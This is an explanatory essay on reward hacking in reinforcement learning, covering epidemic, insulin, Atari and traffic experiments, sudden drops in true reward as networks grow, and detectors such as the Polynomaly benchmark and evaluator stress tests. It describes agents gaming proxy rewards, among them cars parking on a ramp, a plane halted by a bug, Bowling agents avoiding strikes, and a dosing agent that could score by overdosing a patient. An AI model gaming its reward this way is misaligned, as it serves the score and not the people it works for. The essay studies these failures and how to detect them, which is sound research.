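| Political cost | 10 | 0 to 1 | 10 for tightening when nobody is ill |

Although the weight on illness is 100 times the weight on restrictions, a full hospital lowers the reward as much per day as the strictest stage of restrictions. Political cost can easily outweigh both, and the proxy omits it. With these weights, true reward is almost certain to fall steeply once an agent starts tightening restrictions before people fall ill.

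Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' formula uses a penalty of 0.02 for changes of stage, while Liu and colleagues use 0.01. The difference hardly matters because both are tiny next to the political penalty.

The original reward, designed by Kompella and colleagues, also had no political term. It penalised critical cases only when they exceeded the hospital's capacity, and added penalties for strict stages and for switching between stages. By the labels used in 2022, this reward was a flawed proxy, though it was designed in good faith. Kompella and colleagues call their conversion of stages into costs arbitrary and say that real policymakers would need to use the actual economic costs.

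### Why restricting early pays

Pan and colleagues found that a larger model tightened restrictions much sooner than a smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average stage of restrictions low. The early tightening is surprising at first, because the proxy penalizes strict restrictions.

While only a few people carry the virus, a short period of strict rules can break most of the chains of infection. If the government waits, infections multiply, and many people are already infected by the time the hospital starts to fill. The government then has to keep strict rules in place for longer, and there are still more critical cases. Acting early therefore lowers the reward at first but prevents larger losses weeks later.

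A small network probably has difficulty finding this policy, because it has to react to a handful of positive tests, some of them false, and the benefit comes long after the action. A rule such as "tighten when many people are ill" is easier to learn because the illness and its penalty appear together.

This example compares two governments, using invented numbers and the weights above. The first moves to stage 4 when 0.1 per cent of the town is infected, stays there for 20 days and then relaxes restrictions. Over 30 days, an average of 0.05 per cent of people are critically ill. The second waits until the outbreak is large, needs 40 days at stage 4, and has 0.5 per cent of people critically ill throughout. The example ignores the few days at intermediate stages and assumes that political cost rises linearly as the infected share falls from 0.5 per cent to zero.

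| | Restricts early | Restricts late |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| Critical illness | −0.15 | −2.00 |
| Changes of stage | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| **Proxy reward** | **−2.23** | **−6.08** |
| Political cost | −32.00 | 0 |
| **True reward** | **−34.23** | **−6.08** |

Restricting early is better for health and the economy, so the early policy scores almost 4 points higher on the proxy. The true reward also includes political cost, which subtracts 8 points for each of the policy's four tightenings, or 32 points in total. If the weight on political cost were below about 1.2 instead of 10, the early policy would score higher on the true reward as well.

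### More tests, slightly lower true reward

When Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing, the true reward fell slightly and the proxy reward stayed about level. One possible reason for the fall is that more testing reveals an outbreak while it is still small. An agent with few tests may learn of the outbreak only when people become seriously ill, by which time tightening restrictions has no political cost. With more tests, it can act while the infected share is still below 0.5 per cent, when tightening still has a political cost. This doesn't explain why the proxy reward stayed level, since acting sooner should have raised it.

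Testing also complicates the experiment because it can change the epidemic as well as what the agent observes. Even under the most basic restrictions, the simulator asks people who test positive to stay at home. Kompella and colleagues found that testing everyone every day and quarantining those who tested positive often stamped out the disease. More testing could therefore keep the infected share low for longer. Any tightening during that time would add political cost, so the true reward could fall even if the agent made no better use of what it observed.

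The small decline is weak evidence that better observation leads to more proxy gaming. A cleaner experiment would give the agent more accurate figures without telling the inhabitants their results.

### Was it wrong to restrict early?

Kompella and colleagues, who included epidemiologists, write that an ideal response to a new disease would be to stop all non-essential contact and quarantine the infected until the last of them recovers. They add that the window for doing this at little economic cost is very small. The larger agents' behaviour looks like an attempt to use that window. An official who saw only the intensive care and restriction figures would have preferred the larger agents.

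Pan and colleagues object that restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest. Unrest would be a serious harm, but it never happens in the simulator. An inhabitant's probability of ignoring the rules is a parameter, and nothing in Kompella and colleagues' description makes it rise when the government acts without visible cause. The experimenters subtract a political cost afterwards. If unrest in the simulator led people to break the rules, infections would rise and the proxy would reflect part of the damage. A capable agent might then learn to wait until the public could see a reason for restrictions, even with no political term in its reward.

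Pan and colleagues don't mention it, but a better reason to penalise early restrictions is that the simulation has no false alarms. Every run begins with a few infected people, so the agent can learn that the first positive tests always mean an epidemic. A real government sees many warning signs that aren't followed by an epidemic, and closing the schools each time would do a great deal of harm. A penalty for acting on weak evidence is a crude way to represent that harm.

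Later results also suggest that agents could avoid the political penalty without losing much on the other terms. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on each of the two rewards, the median true reward was −29.57 for agents trained on the proxy and −2.65 for agents trained on the true reward. Every term in the true reward is a penalty, so an agent that scored −2.65 lost at most 2.65 points on health, restrictions and changes of stage combined, while avoiding nearly all the political penalty. In this simulated town, a government could wait for visible cases and still control the epidemic.

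This makes the omission a flaw for any designer who cares about public consent. It doesn't show that the larger agents governed badly, since that depends on the weight given to political cost.

### A simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes chronic health problems, while too much can quickly lower it enough to cause a coma or death. Patients who manage their own insulin have to judge doses several times a day, so engineers have tried to connect a glucose monitor to an insulin pump and let software choose the dose.

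The UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padova, models the body as connected compartments. The liver produces glucose, the gut absorbs it from meals, and injected insulin lowers blood glucose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used an open-source version with 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. It added meals that vary at random in number, size and timing.

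Fox and colleagues' agent chooses 288 doses a day. It gets no notice of meals, so it has to infer them from rises in the noisy glucose readings. The patients also need anywhere from 16 to 60 units of insulin a day, so Fox and colleagues scaled the largest possible dose to each patient and made half of the network's output range mean "no insulin".

### Scoring health

The reward at each step is the negative of a risk index, which converts a glucose level b, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), into a single number:

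risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This formula gives an index of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, as Fox and colleagues state. The formula printed in their paper has a misplaced bracket and a slightly different first constant, and gives about 553 at 70 mg/dL.

The risk is zero at a glucose level of about 139 mg/dL and rises on both sides, but much faster on the low side. A fall in glucose from 70 to 50 mg/dL raises the risk from 25 to 56. Glucose has to climb from 280 to 400 mg/dL for the same increase on the high side. The asymmetry makes sense because low glucose is the more immediate danger.

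The choice of index also affects what an agent learns. Fox and colleagues compared their agent with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that sets the dose from how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. They had tuned the controller to minimise the same index. The median share of time with low glucose was 1.98 per cent under the controller and 0.73 per cent under the agent, but the share with high glucose was higher under the agent, at 26.2 per cent compared with 24.7 per cent. That is probably a good trade for most patients, but someone more worried about complications in 20 years might want a different index.

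A low average on the risk index can also be a poor guide to whether the patient survives, even though the index is the measure of health that the agents were trained on. Fox and colleagues saved many versions of each agent during training and had to choose one to test. When they chose the version with the lowest average risk on ten days of validation data, nearly a fifth of the test runs ended in what they call catastrophic failure, with glucose below 5 mg/dL. When they first excluded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during validation, the failure rate dropped to 0.07 per cent.

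### When an early death raises the score

When the reward is never positive, an agent can also raise its score by ending the run quickly, because further steps can only lower the total. In this simulator, a run ends when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, which in practice means the patient dies.

If an agent keeps a patient at a risk of 10, its discounted future rewards add up to −10 / (1 − 0.99) = −1,000, using Fox and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99. If death ended the run without a penalty, that total would be 0 after death. The agent would therefore score higher by killing the patient with a large overdose, which is not a hard exploit to find.

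Fox and colleagues noticed this and subtracted 100,000 points whenever a run ended that way. With this penalty, dying always scores worse than staying alive. The highest risk within the permitted range is about 402, at 10 mg/dL, and even staying there forever would lose only about 40,200 points. On six of the virtual patients, adding the penalty reduced catastrophic failures from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent of runs.

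When they adapted an already trained agent to a new patient, they instead dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward, so that each step earned points as long as glucose stayed between about 36 and 573 mg/dL. Adding a constant to every reward changes which behavior scores best only because the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts.

Simulators are well suited to finding such failures. Fox and colleagues counted 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day runs of the adapted agents, but none in the runs from the first five random seeds, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time. A modest clinical trial could easily miss a fault this rare. The failure rate does not carry over to real patients, however, because people with diabetes commonly eat something sugary when their glucose falls, and the simulated patients never do.

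### Safer treatment at a higher price

Pan and colleagues used treatment cost as the true reward, combining the costs of hospital visits and insulin. An emergency visit for low glucose costs 1,350 dollars, and a unit of insulin costs 0.32 dollars. Larger models lowered the risk further than smaller ones but gave more insulin, and their total cost was higher.

Timing could explain why more insulin came with less danger of low glucose. Fox and colleagues' agent delivered most of its insulin for a meal within an hour, while the PID controller took more than 90 minutes. Late insulin can still be working after the glucose from the meal has gone, which pushes blood glucose too low.

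The prices imply a break-even point:

1,350 / 0.32 ≈ 4,219 units

Extra insulin pays for itself if it prevents at least one emergency visit for every 4,219 units. The virtual patients take that much insulin in total over 70 to 264 days. If a larger model gives a patient 4 more units a day, the extra insulin costs $1.28 a day, or about $467 a year, so it has to prevent roughly one visit every three years to pay for itself. It could save money for a patient who would otherwise need an emergency visit every year, but not for one who would need a visit every ten years, even if the agent prevented every visit.

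The conclusion therefore depends on the patient and the price of insulin. At $0.10 a unit, one avoided visit would pay for 13,500 units, and treatment by the larger models might well have cost less.

In the insulin task, the true reward fell gradually, without the threshold seen in the epidemic task. This is unsurprising, because an agent can raise each insulin dose by a small amount, and the bill grows in proportion. In the epidemic simulator, an agent can only move by whole stages, and it can lose up to 10 points from a single early move.

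### Swapping the two rewards

Training an agent to minimize cost would be dangerous. Pan and colleagues describe this cost as the expense of insulin and of emergency visits for low glucose. An agent that gave no insulin would incur neither expense, so the lowest-cost policy would leave the diabetes untreated, which is fatal.

Laidlaw and colleagues in effect tested this when they reversed the two rewards. The agent they trained on cost let glucose drift far outside the healthy range, and its health score was about eight times worse than that of a policy that imitated an ordinary PID controller. They also note that a policy only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin can produce very different glucose levels, because the small shortfalls accumulate over hundreds of doses.

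The two experiments apply the label "true" to opposite rewards, so the label must come from the researchers' judgement about whose interests count and how much, rather than from the simulator. In both cases, they made that judgement without asking a patient. Training on health left the patient with a higher bill, but training on cost endangered the patient's life. Most patients would presumably want the reward to include both health and cost, with far more weight on staying alive. By that standard, both rewards are flawed proxies, and cost is much worse.

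The epidemic task is lopsided in the same way. A government that cared only about political cost could avoid all of it by never tightening restrictions, and in Kompella and colleagues' run without restrictions, everybody caught the virus. Political cost makes sense as one term among several, but it would be a very bad goal by itself.

There is still a good argument for counting the price of insulin, for health as much as financial reasons. Pan and colleagues cite research on patients who use less insulin than they need because of its cost. A real patient who cannot afford the larger model's treatment might skip doses and end up less healthy than on a cheaper plan. The virtual patient receives every dose, so the simulator records only the benefit of the expensive treatment. Political cost fills a similar gap, since the simulated public does not lose patience with early restrictions. In both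 tasks, the extra term represents a human reaction that the simulator leaves out, and its weight is a guess about how strong that reaction would be.

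## Atari games and the proxies that did no harm

The true reward is easier to agree on in an Atari game than in insulin dosing, because the game keeps a score. Researchers had caught agents gaming their rewards in Atari games for years before Pan and colleagues tested one, Riverraid. But larger networks did no worse on the true reward under either of the two flawed Riverraid proxies, or under one traffic proxy and one epidemic proxy.

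### Earlier reports from Atari

Some agents find a small reward that they can collect repeatedly and then do little else. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained agents on 61 games and saw this in at least five. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent kept taking the same bonus until the game timed out. Agents fell into similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

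These loops may not be proxy gaming, although they resemble the circling boat in Coast Runners. Toromanoff and colleagues describe them as sub-optimal, meaning that the agent settled early on a low-scoring policy and never found a better one. In Kangaroo, for example, it collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. An agent that explored more might well have left the loop and scored higher, in which case the loops resulted from too little capability.

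Bowling is a clearer case. The training program limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent was training on a proxy for the score. Ten strikes in a row lead to one large reward of 300, which the program counted as 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one by one, because this earned it many small rewards, even though its score was bad.

Other reports concern reward networks trained on human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained such a network on people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. This is a poor result, but the true reward need not have fallen, because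 a player who moves at random loses by about 20 points and an endless rally at nil–nil is a large improvement on that.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did record a fall in game scores in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They took learned rewards from successful runs on nine games, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted. The learned reward was only roughly right over short intervals, and they found that agents could exploit the imprecise timing. For example, if the predicted reward arrives slightly before the player picks up an object, an agent might earn more predicted reward by repeatedly approaching the object than by taking it.

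Such reports show that agents game rewards, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Ibarz and colleagues found gaming in three of nine games, but they had added those three because they are unusually hard to explore. They also found persistent gaming only when they froze the reward. While people or a simulated judge kept comparing new clips, they could mark an exploit as bad soon after it appeared.

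The reports also don't establish how capability affects gaming. The falling scores in the frozen-reward runs fit the idea that more optimisation makes performance worse, but none of the three groups set out to compare gaming in weaker and stronger agents.

### A pacifist run in Riverraid

One of the two Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, which Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". The true reward was the game score. This looks like one of the worst of the nine proxies, because shooting is an obvious way to score points.

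The proxy did no harm as the networks grew, because flying well was the main way to raise it and also raised the score. The larger networks steered better, shot less, survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points.

The penalty may even have helped. In Riverraid, a player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or pick it up and play for longer. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents trained on the score don't treat the container as a bonus, and so die quickly. An agent that loses reward for every shot has an incentive to leave the container intact. If this explanation is right, the proxy could be a better training reward than the score, though testing this would require directly comparing agents trained on each.

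The one exception to this result is that some agents exploited a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level. The game continues but the plane doesn't move, so it can't crash and doesn't need to shoot. If the proxy gives one point for each frame of survival and subtracts points for each shot, a motionless plane earns the maximum on every frame. The best policy under this proxy is therefore to use the bug, even though the plane never reaches a checkpoint.

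So the proxy was harmless to the extent that most agents didn't find, or at least didn't settle on, the policy that scores highest on it. Pan and colleagues don't link the bug to network size, and the overall trend suggests the larger networks didn't rely on it.

Toromanoff and colleagues found similar faults in other games. BattleZone, for example, sometimes got stuck so badly that more than 20 hours of random play neither earned a reward nor ended the game. They recommend ending any run after five minutes without reward. That rule would catch the halted plane only if it used the game score, because the plane keeps collecting the pacifist reward.

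Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because the underlying fault is a false assumption about the environment, and designers make such assumptions outside simulators too. They give the example of a traffic system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes.

### Smooth flight and longer training

The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, larger networks did no harm here either. But when they trained an agent for longer on a proxy with this flaw, its true reward at first rose with the proxy reward, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

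In a hypothetical example, the true reward is the number of frames survived minus the number of jerky movements, but the proxy subtracts only a tenth as much for each jerky movement.

| Stage of training | Frames survived | Jerky movements | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 50 | 195 | 150 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 300 | 970 | 700 |
| Late | 1,200 | 800 | 1,120 | 400 |

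Between the early and middle stages, the agent learns to avoid obvious crashes. It gains 3.2 frames for each extra jerky movement, which is worthwhile under either reward. After that, only the difficult crashes remain, and avoiding them takes a lot of dodging. The agent now gains only 0.4 frames for each extra jerky movement, which is still worthwhile under the proxy but not under the true reward.

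More generally, let v be the weight of a penalty in the proxy and w its larger weight in the true reward. A change in behaviour that adds to the penalised quantity raises the proxy and lowers the true reward only if

v < (benefit gained per unit of the penalised quantity) < w

If the benefit is above w, both rewards rise. If it is below v, the proxy falls, so training won't push the agent that way. A misweighted reward is dangerous only where the agent can find trades whose benefit is between v and w, and those may appear late in training or not at all.

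This does not explain why increasing network size did no harm when longer training did. Pan and colleagues may have stopped training the networks of different sizes before trading true reward for proxy reward became worthwhile. Alternatively, jerky steering may take so little skill that small networks learned it as readily as large ones. True reward would then have been low at every size, with no decline as size increased.

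The second possibility applies to all four harmless proxies. Pan and colleagues recorded whether the true reward fell as networks grew, which would not reveal a flaw that damaged every network equally. Ruling out such a flaw would require plotting the true reward throughout training for each network size, or comparing these agents with others trained on the true reward.

The results may also disagree because the researchers used two different rewards. Their summary gives the goal as scoring points while flying smoothly, but they describe the true reward in the training test as staying alive while flying smoothly.

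### Too little weight on acceleration and on health

The other two harmless proxies were also misweighted, with too small a penalty on acceleration in the traffic task and on harm to health in the epidemic task. Pan and colleagues don't describe what the agents did under either proxy, but the inequality above may explain why the agents' size made no difference.

In the acceleration case, the agent may have had few ways to shorten journeys by making them less comfortable. A car that forces its way into a gap makes the drivers behind it brake, which slows them down and makes their ride less comfortable. If jerky driving usually lengthens journeys, an agent rewarded almost entirely for short journey times will drive fairly smoothly anyway.

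The size of the error probably matters more in the epidemic. In the earlier example, the government that restricted late lost 4.08 points to strict rules and changes of stage, and 2 points to critical illness, which had a weight of 10. Suppose another government never restricts anything, and 3 per cent of the town is critically ill for 30 days. The table shows each government's total loss as the weight on illness falls.

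| Weight on critical illness | Restricts late | Never restricts | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true reward) | 6.08 | 9.00 | Restricts late |
| 7 | 5.48 | 6.30 | Restricts late |
| 5 | 5.08 | 4.50 | Never restricts |

With these invented numbers, a designer could cut the weight on the health term by 40 per cent without changing which policy scores higher. Below a weight of about 5.8, never restricting and letting the epidemic run would score higher on the proxy. That policy is also easy to learn, so networks of every size would probably learn it. A misweighted health term that did no harm in one experiment could therefore be disastrous if the error were slightly larger.

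The verdict on acceleration seems to clash with the seven of ten policies that Pan and colleagues labelled as problematic under a misweighted reward on the merge network. They don't name the misweighting, but it was very probably acceleration. They had only two misweighted traffic rewards and labelled policies for one on the merge and the other on the bottleneck. The reward that penalises lane changes too lightly fits the bottleneck, where four lanes narrow to one. Labels left in the web version of their appendix also support this reading. A pair of graphs labelled "accel" shows no gaming, while a pair labelled "bottle" does.

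If so, the two results are still compatible, because the labels are relative. The seven may just have been worse drivers than the best three, and some may have been small networks that had learned little. The researchers chose a larger acceptable policy for this proxy than for any other, which would fit that reading but doesn't prove it.

### Why correlation is a weak safeguard

Perhaps the harmful proxies were just bad ones that had little to do with the goal. Pan and colleagues checked this with the Pearson correlation between the two rewards:

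r = cov(P, T) / (σ_P σ_T)

P is the proxy reward for a whole run, T is the true reward, cov is their covariance, and each σ is a standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two rewards rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The researchers calculated it separately for barely trained and trained policies.

Negatively correlated pairs of rewards showed the most gaming, and pairs with a very high correlation showed none. But gaming also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive, so bad proxies don't fully explain it.

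A high correlation doesn't show that a proxy is safe, because all 30 runs in each calculation come from the same policy. They differ through chance, such as where the traffic happens to be when a car reaches the ramp. Gaming is a difference between policies, so the correlation within one policy can easily miss it, as another invented example shows.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, proxy reward | 10 | 12 | 14 |
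| Small network, true reward | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Large network, proxy reward | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Large network, true reward | 30 | 32 | 34 |

Within each network, a lucky run scores higher on both proxy and true reward, and the correlation between the two is 1. But the large network scores 10 points higher than the small one on proxy reward and 20 points lower on true reward, so the correlation across all six runs is about −0.89.

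It probably helps more to ask whether the agent can reach some behaviour that earns more proxy reward than doing the task well. Stopping on the ramp was such a behaviour, and so was restricting early when the proxy left out political cost. Under the acceleration proxy there may have been none. In Riverraid, halting the plane was one, but it depended on a bug. A designer can't tell from the reward formula alone whether such a behaviour exists, because that depends on how the traffic, the virus or the game responds to the agent.

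The correlation between mean speed and the true reward depends heavily on behaviour. It was negative for Pan and colleagues' own agents but positive under Laidlaw and colleagues' imitation of human driving. The two groups also measured different things, since Laidlaw and colleagues compared the rewards moment by moment and Pan and colleagues compared totals for whole runs.

The difference in driving is probably more important. In ordinary traffic, a low mean speed usually means congestion, which makes everyone late. That link no longer holds once a car parks on the ramp, and even a barely trained agent might weaken it by accident if it lingers there. The positive correlation also broke down when Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent to maximise mean speed.

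A designer who checked the pacifist reward against ordinary flights in Riverraid would have the same problem. In those flights, a plane that survives longer usually passes more checkpoints and scores more points. A plane that hangs motionless at the start of the level survives without doing either, but it wouldn't appear in the data until an agent had found the bug.

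## Sudden drops in true reward and attempts to detect them

Pan and colleagues report phase transitions in four of their nine tests, three in traffic and one in the epidemic. In each, the true reward dropped sharply once networks passed a particular size. Tests on small networks can therefore miss a harmful behaviour, just as data from ordinary flights in Riverraid would not show the plane halting.

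### Why a threshold would matter

Engineers often predict how a large system will behave by testing smaller ones and extending the trend. Suppose that networks with 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 parameters earn true rewards of 40, 44, 47 and 49 (invented numbers). Each network is roughly three times the size of the one before, and a straight line through the four scores predicts about 52 for a network with 10,000 parameters. But an agent of that size might score 15 if it has learned to park on the ramp, and the first four scores would have given no sign of the drop.

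Watching the proxy reward wouldn't help either, since parking on the ramp raises it. A gradual decline, like the one in the insulin task, is easier to manage because a designer who occasionally measures the true reward can see it falling and stop.

Pan and colleagues made the claim about thresholds in a 2021 workshop version of their work, and said that such thresholds make it harder to monitor the safety of machine-learning systems. In the full paper, they support research on forecasting what larger models will be able to do by extrapolating from smaller ones, but conclude that extrapolation alone cannot ensure safety.

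### How good the evidence for a threshold is

Pan and colleagues don't state how many agents they trained at each network size, how much the results varied between training runs, or what rule they used to place the threshold line. These omissions are serious because two reinforcement learning runs with the same network and reward start from different random weights and gather different experience, so one can produce a car that merges and the other a car that stops.

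Random variation of this kind can look like a threshold. Suppose the chance that training produces an agent that parks the car instead of merging rises steadily over five network sizes, from 10 per cent to 30, 50, 70 and 90. A researcher who trains one agent at each size will see a clean switch about 57 per cent of the time, with every agent up to some size merging and every larger one parking, even though there is no threshold. If the researcher trained 50 agents at each size, the average true reward would fall in fairly even steps.

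How sudden a decline looks also depends on the scale of the graph. Researchers normally plot network size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same amount. If the axis runs from 100 parameters to a million, a decline between 100,000 and a million fills only a quarter of the width and can look sudden. On an ordinary axis, the same decline would fill nine-tenths of the width and look gradual. The logarithmic axis is still more sensible, because engineers tend to double a network or make it ten times larger, and a decline that fits within one such jump will surprise them however it is plotted.

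A sudden change in true reward can also be real without a sudden change in ability. For example, a car on a ramp either merges or stays put. As networks grow, the proxy returns an agent can get from merging and from stopping may both change smoothly, but training favours whichever is higher. When the other option becomes the higher one, the agent switches behaviour and the true reward changes abruptly. Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect such changes.

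This explanation fits the gradual decline in the insulin task, where the agent could adjust each dose finely. If it is right, the thresholds depend partly on the actions each simulator allows, and a designer might guess where they will occur.

It would also mean that the true reward gives poor early warning. A driving policy assigns probabilities to different accelerations, and the probability of braking on the ramp might rise gradually over several network sizes before any car stops. Pan and colleagues recommend interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a network, as a way to identify new behaviour before it dominates. They don't report any such measurements on either side of their thresholds.

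Three of the four cases come from the same traffic simulator, so the four are not fully independent. The paper also describes how behaviour changed in only two of the four, the parked cars and the early restrictions.

No one appears to have published a replication that varies network size in these simulators. Later groups have reused the simulators for other purposes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, used the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks to test a way of repairing flawed rewards. Settling whether true reward drops suddenly would require training ten or more agents at each of several network sizes around a supposed threshold and plotting every agent's score.

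The evidence that the drops are sharp is still weak. But some larger networks settled on behaviour that the smaller ones had not shown, so a designer who has tested only small networks has little reason to trust a large one, whether the change is sudden or spread over a tenfold increase in size.

### The Polynomaly benchmark

If tests on small networks can't show that larger ones are safe, a designer has to inspect each trained policy, often without being able to measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues created a benchmark for this task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible, and an unknown policy, which it must classify as acceptable or problematic.

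The benchmark contains 74 policies, 38 of them problematic, across four traffic tasks and one epidemic task. The researcher who labelled the policies averaged each one's true reward over 5 to 32 rollouts. The benchmark leaves out ambiguous policies, which made detection easier than it would be for a designer, because designers most need help with borderline policies.

Pan and colleagues also supplied some simple detectors, which work as follows:

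1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator.
2. At the states it reaches, work out how likely each policy would be to take each action.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances from the whole run into one number, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).
5. Treat a higher number as more suspicious.

For the third step they used two standard measures. If P and Q are the two policies' action probabilities and M is the average of P and Q, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

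JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

and the *Hellinger distance* is

H(P, Q) = √[½ Σ (√P − √Q)²]

The sums run over all actions, and become integrals when the action is a continuous quantity such as acceleration. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence uses base-2 logarithms, both measures range from 0, when the policies agree exactly, to 1, when they have no action in common. For example, if the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1 and accelerates with probability 0.9, while the unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, the Hellinger distance is about 0.63 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.53.

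### How the detectors did

Pan and colleagues score the detectors mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses at random gets 50 per cent on average, and a perfect one gets 100.

| Task | Problematic policies | Acceptable policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
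|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 7 | 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed near the merge | 9 | 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, mean speed | 7 | 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 9 | 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 6 | 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector is the best on the bottleneck task but does slightly worse than guessing on the epidemic task. The detector based on the range of Hellinger distances does very well on the epidemic task. A designer would have to choose a detector before knowing whether it would work on the task at hand.

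The percentages are also based on very few policies. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, and a score of 88.9 per cent means that the detector ordered 24 of them correctly. Each acceptable policy appears in nine pairs, so replacing one could change the score a lot.

Ordering policies correctly isn't enough for a designer who has one new policy and has to decide whether to use it. That requires a cut-off. Pan and colleagues therefore also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of flagged policies that really are problematic, and *recall* is the share of problematic policies that the detector flags:

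F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the misweighted merge task, all three detectors have a best F1 of 0.824, no better than a rule that flags every policy. Seven of the ten policies there are problematic, so flagging all ten would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and the same F1. The best F1 also assumes that someone picks the cut-off after seeing the labels, which a designer in the field could not do.

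In the epidemic task, switching from the mean to the range of Hellinger distances raises the detector's AUROC from 59.5 to 88.1 per cent. This is probably because a government that restricts early departs from the trusted policy on only a few days. Suppose that the distance is 0.9 on 10 days and 0.1 on the other 190. The mean is 0.14, but the range is 0.8. A harmless policy with a distance of 0.2 every day has a higher mean but a range of zero, so a detector would need to use the range to flag the right policy.

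### Better policies also look unusual

These detectors measure how far a policy is from the trusted one, but not whether it is better or worse. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a policy that merges more smoothly will choose different accelerations, and so will one that stops on the ramp.

This may be why the two mean-based detectors did little better than chance when the proxy was mean speed. The trusted policy for that task is a tiny network and probably drives crudely. Almost any larger network would drive differently, and 16 of the 23 policies were acceptable. A better trusted policy would help, but a designer who had an excellent one would have little reason to train another.

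Harmful policies can also look ordinary at each step. When small shortfalls in insulin accumulate, a detector that compares actions one step at a time would record hundreds of small distances and no large one.

Another weakness comes from running only the unknown policy. Once it has parked a car on the ramp, the detector compares its actions with what the trusted policy would do from a standstill with traffic passing. A trusted policy that always merges may never have encountered that situation in training, so its outputs there may be close to arbitrary, and nobody has checked whether they are a sound basis for comparison.

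It would also be useful to compare the distance-based detectors with a much cruder one that ignores behaviour and flags any network above a certain size. This rule might score well, because Pan and colleagues generated the benchmark's policies by varying network size, and larger networks tended to do worse in most of the tasks. If it matched the distance-based detectors, their scores would be weak evidence that they could recognise gaming when comparing two networks of the same size.

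### Evaluator stress tests

A later paper, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), proposes testing the score itself by changing something that should not matter to the goal and measuring how far the score moves. The method also checks that each change leaves the goal unchanged. The score should move a lot if it depends on a simulator quirk or a text's formatting, and stay about the same if it reflects real success.

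A tester could check whether a simulated robot relies on a bug by slightly changing how the simulator handles contact between surfaces. A robot that really walks should still cover most of the distance, but the one that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground may stop moving. The test needs no trusted policy, and it wouldn't penalise a robot for walking better than expected.

It seems less suited to the parked car. Blocking the ramp doesn't exploit a bug, and it would still raise the score if the cars' braking or arrival times changed slightly, so the score would look robust. A tester could catch the problem by replacing mean speed with travel time, but anyone who thought of doing that would already have found the flaw in the reward.

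Shihab and colleagues also track the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which they say carries over directly between reinforcement learning and language models. This requires measuring the true reward at least occasionally, so it solves an easier problem than the one in Polynomaly.

The current version of the paper, from January 2026, reports results on 2,156 expert-labelled reinforcement learning episodes from 15 environments and five training algorithms. The stress tests had a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent. The first version, from July 2025, reported that 21.3 per cent of labelled episodes involved gaming, or about 459. At those rates, the tests would catch about 375 of them, miss 84 and raise roughly 103 false alarms among the other 1,697.

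Precision would be much lower where gaming is rarer. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 episodes involved gaming, the same method would catch about 82 of the 100 cases but raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

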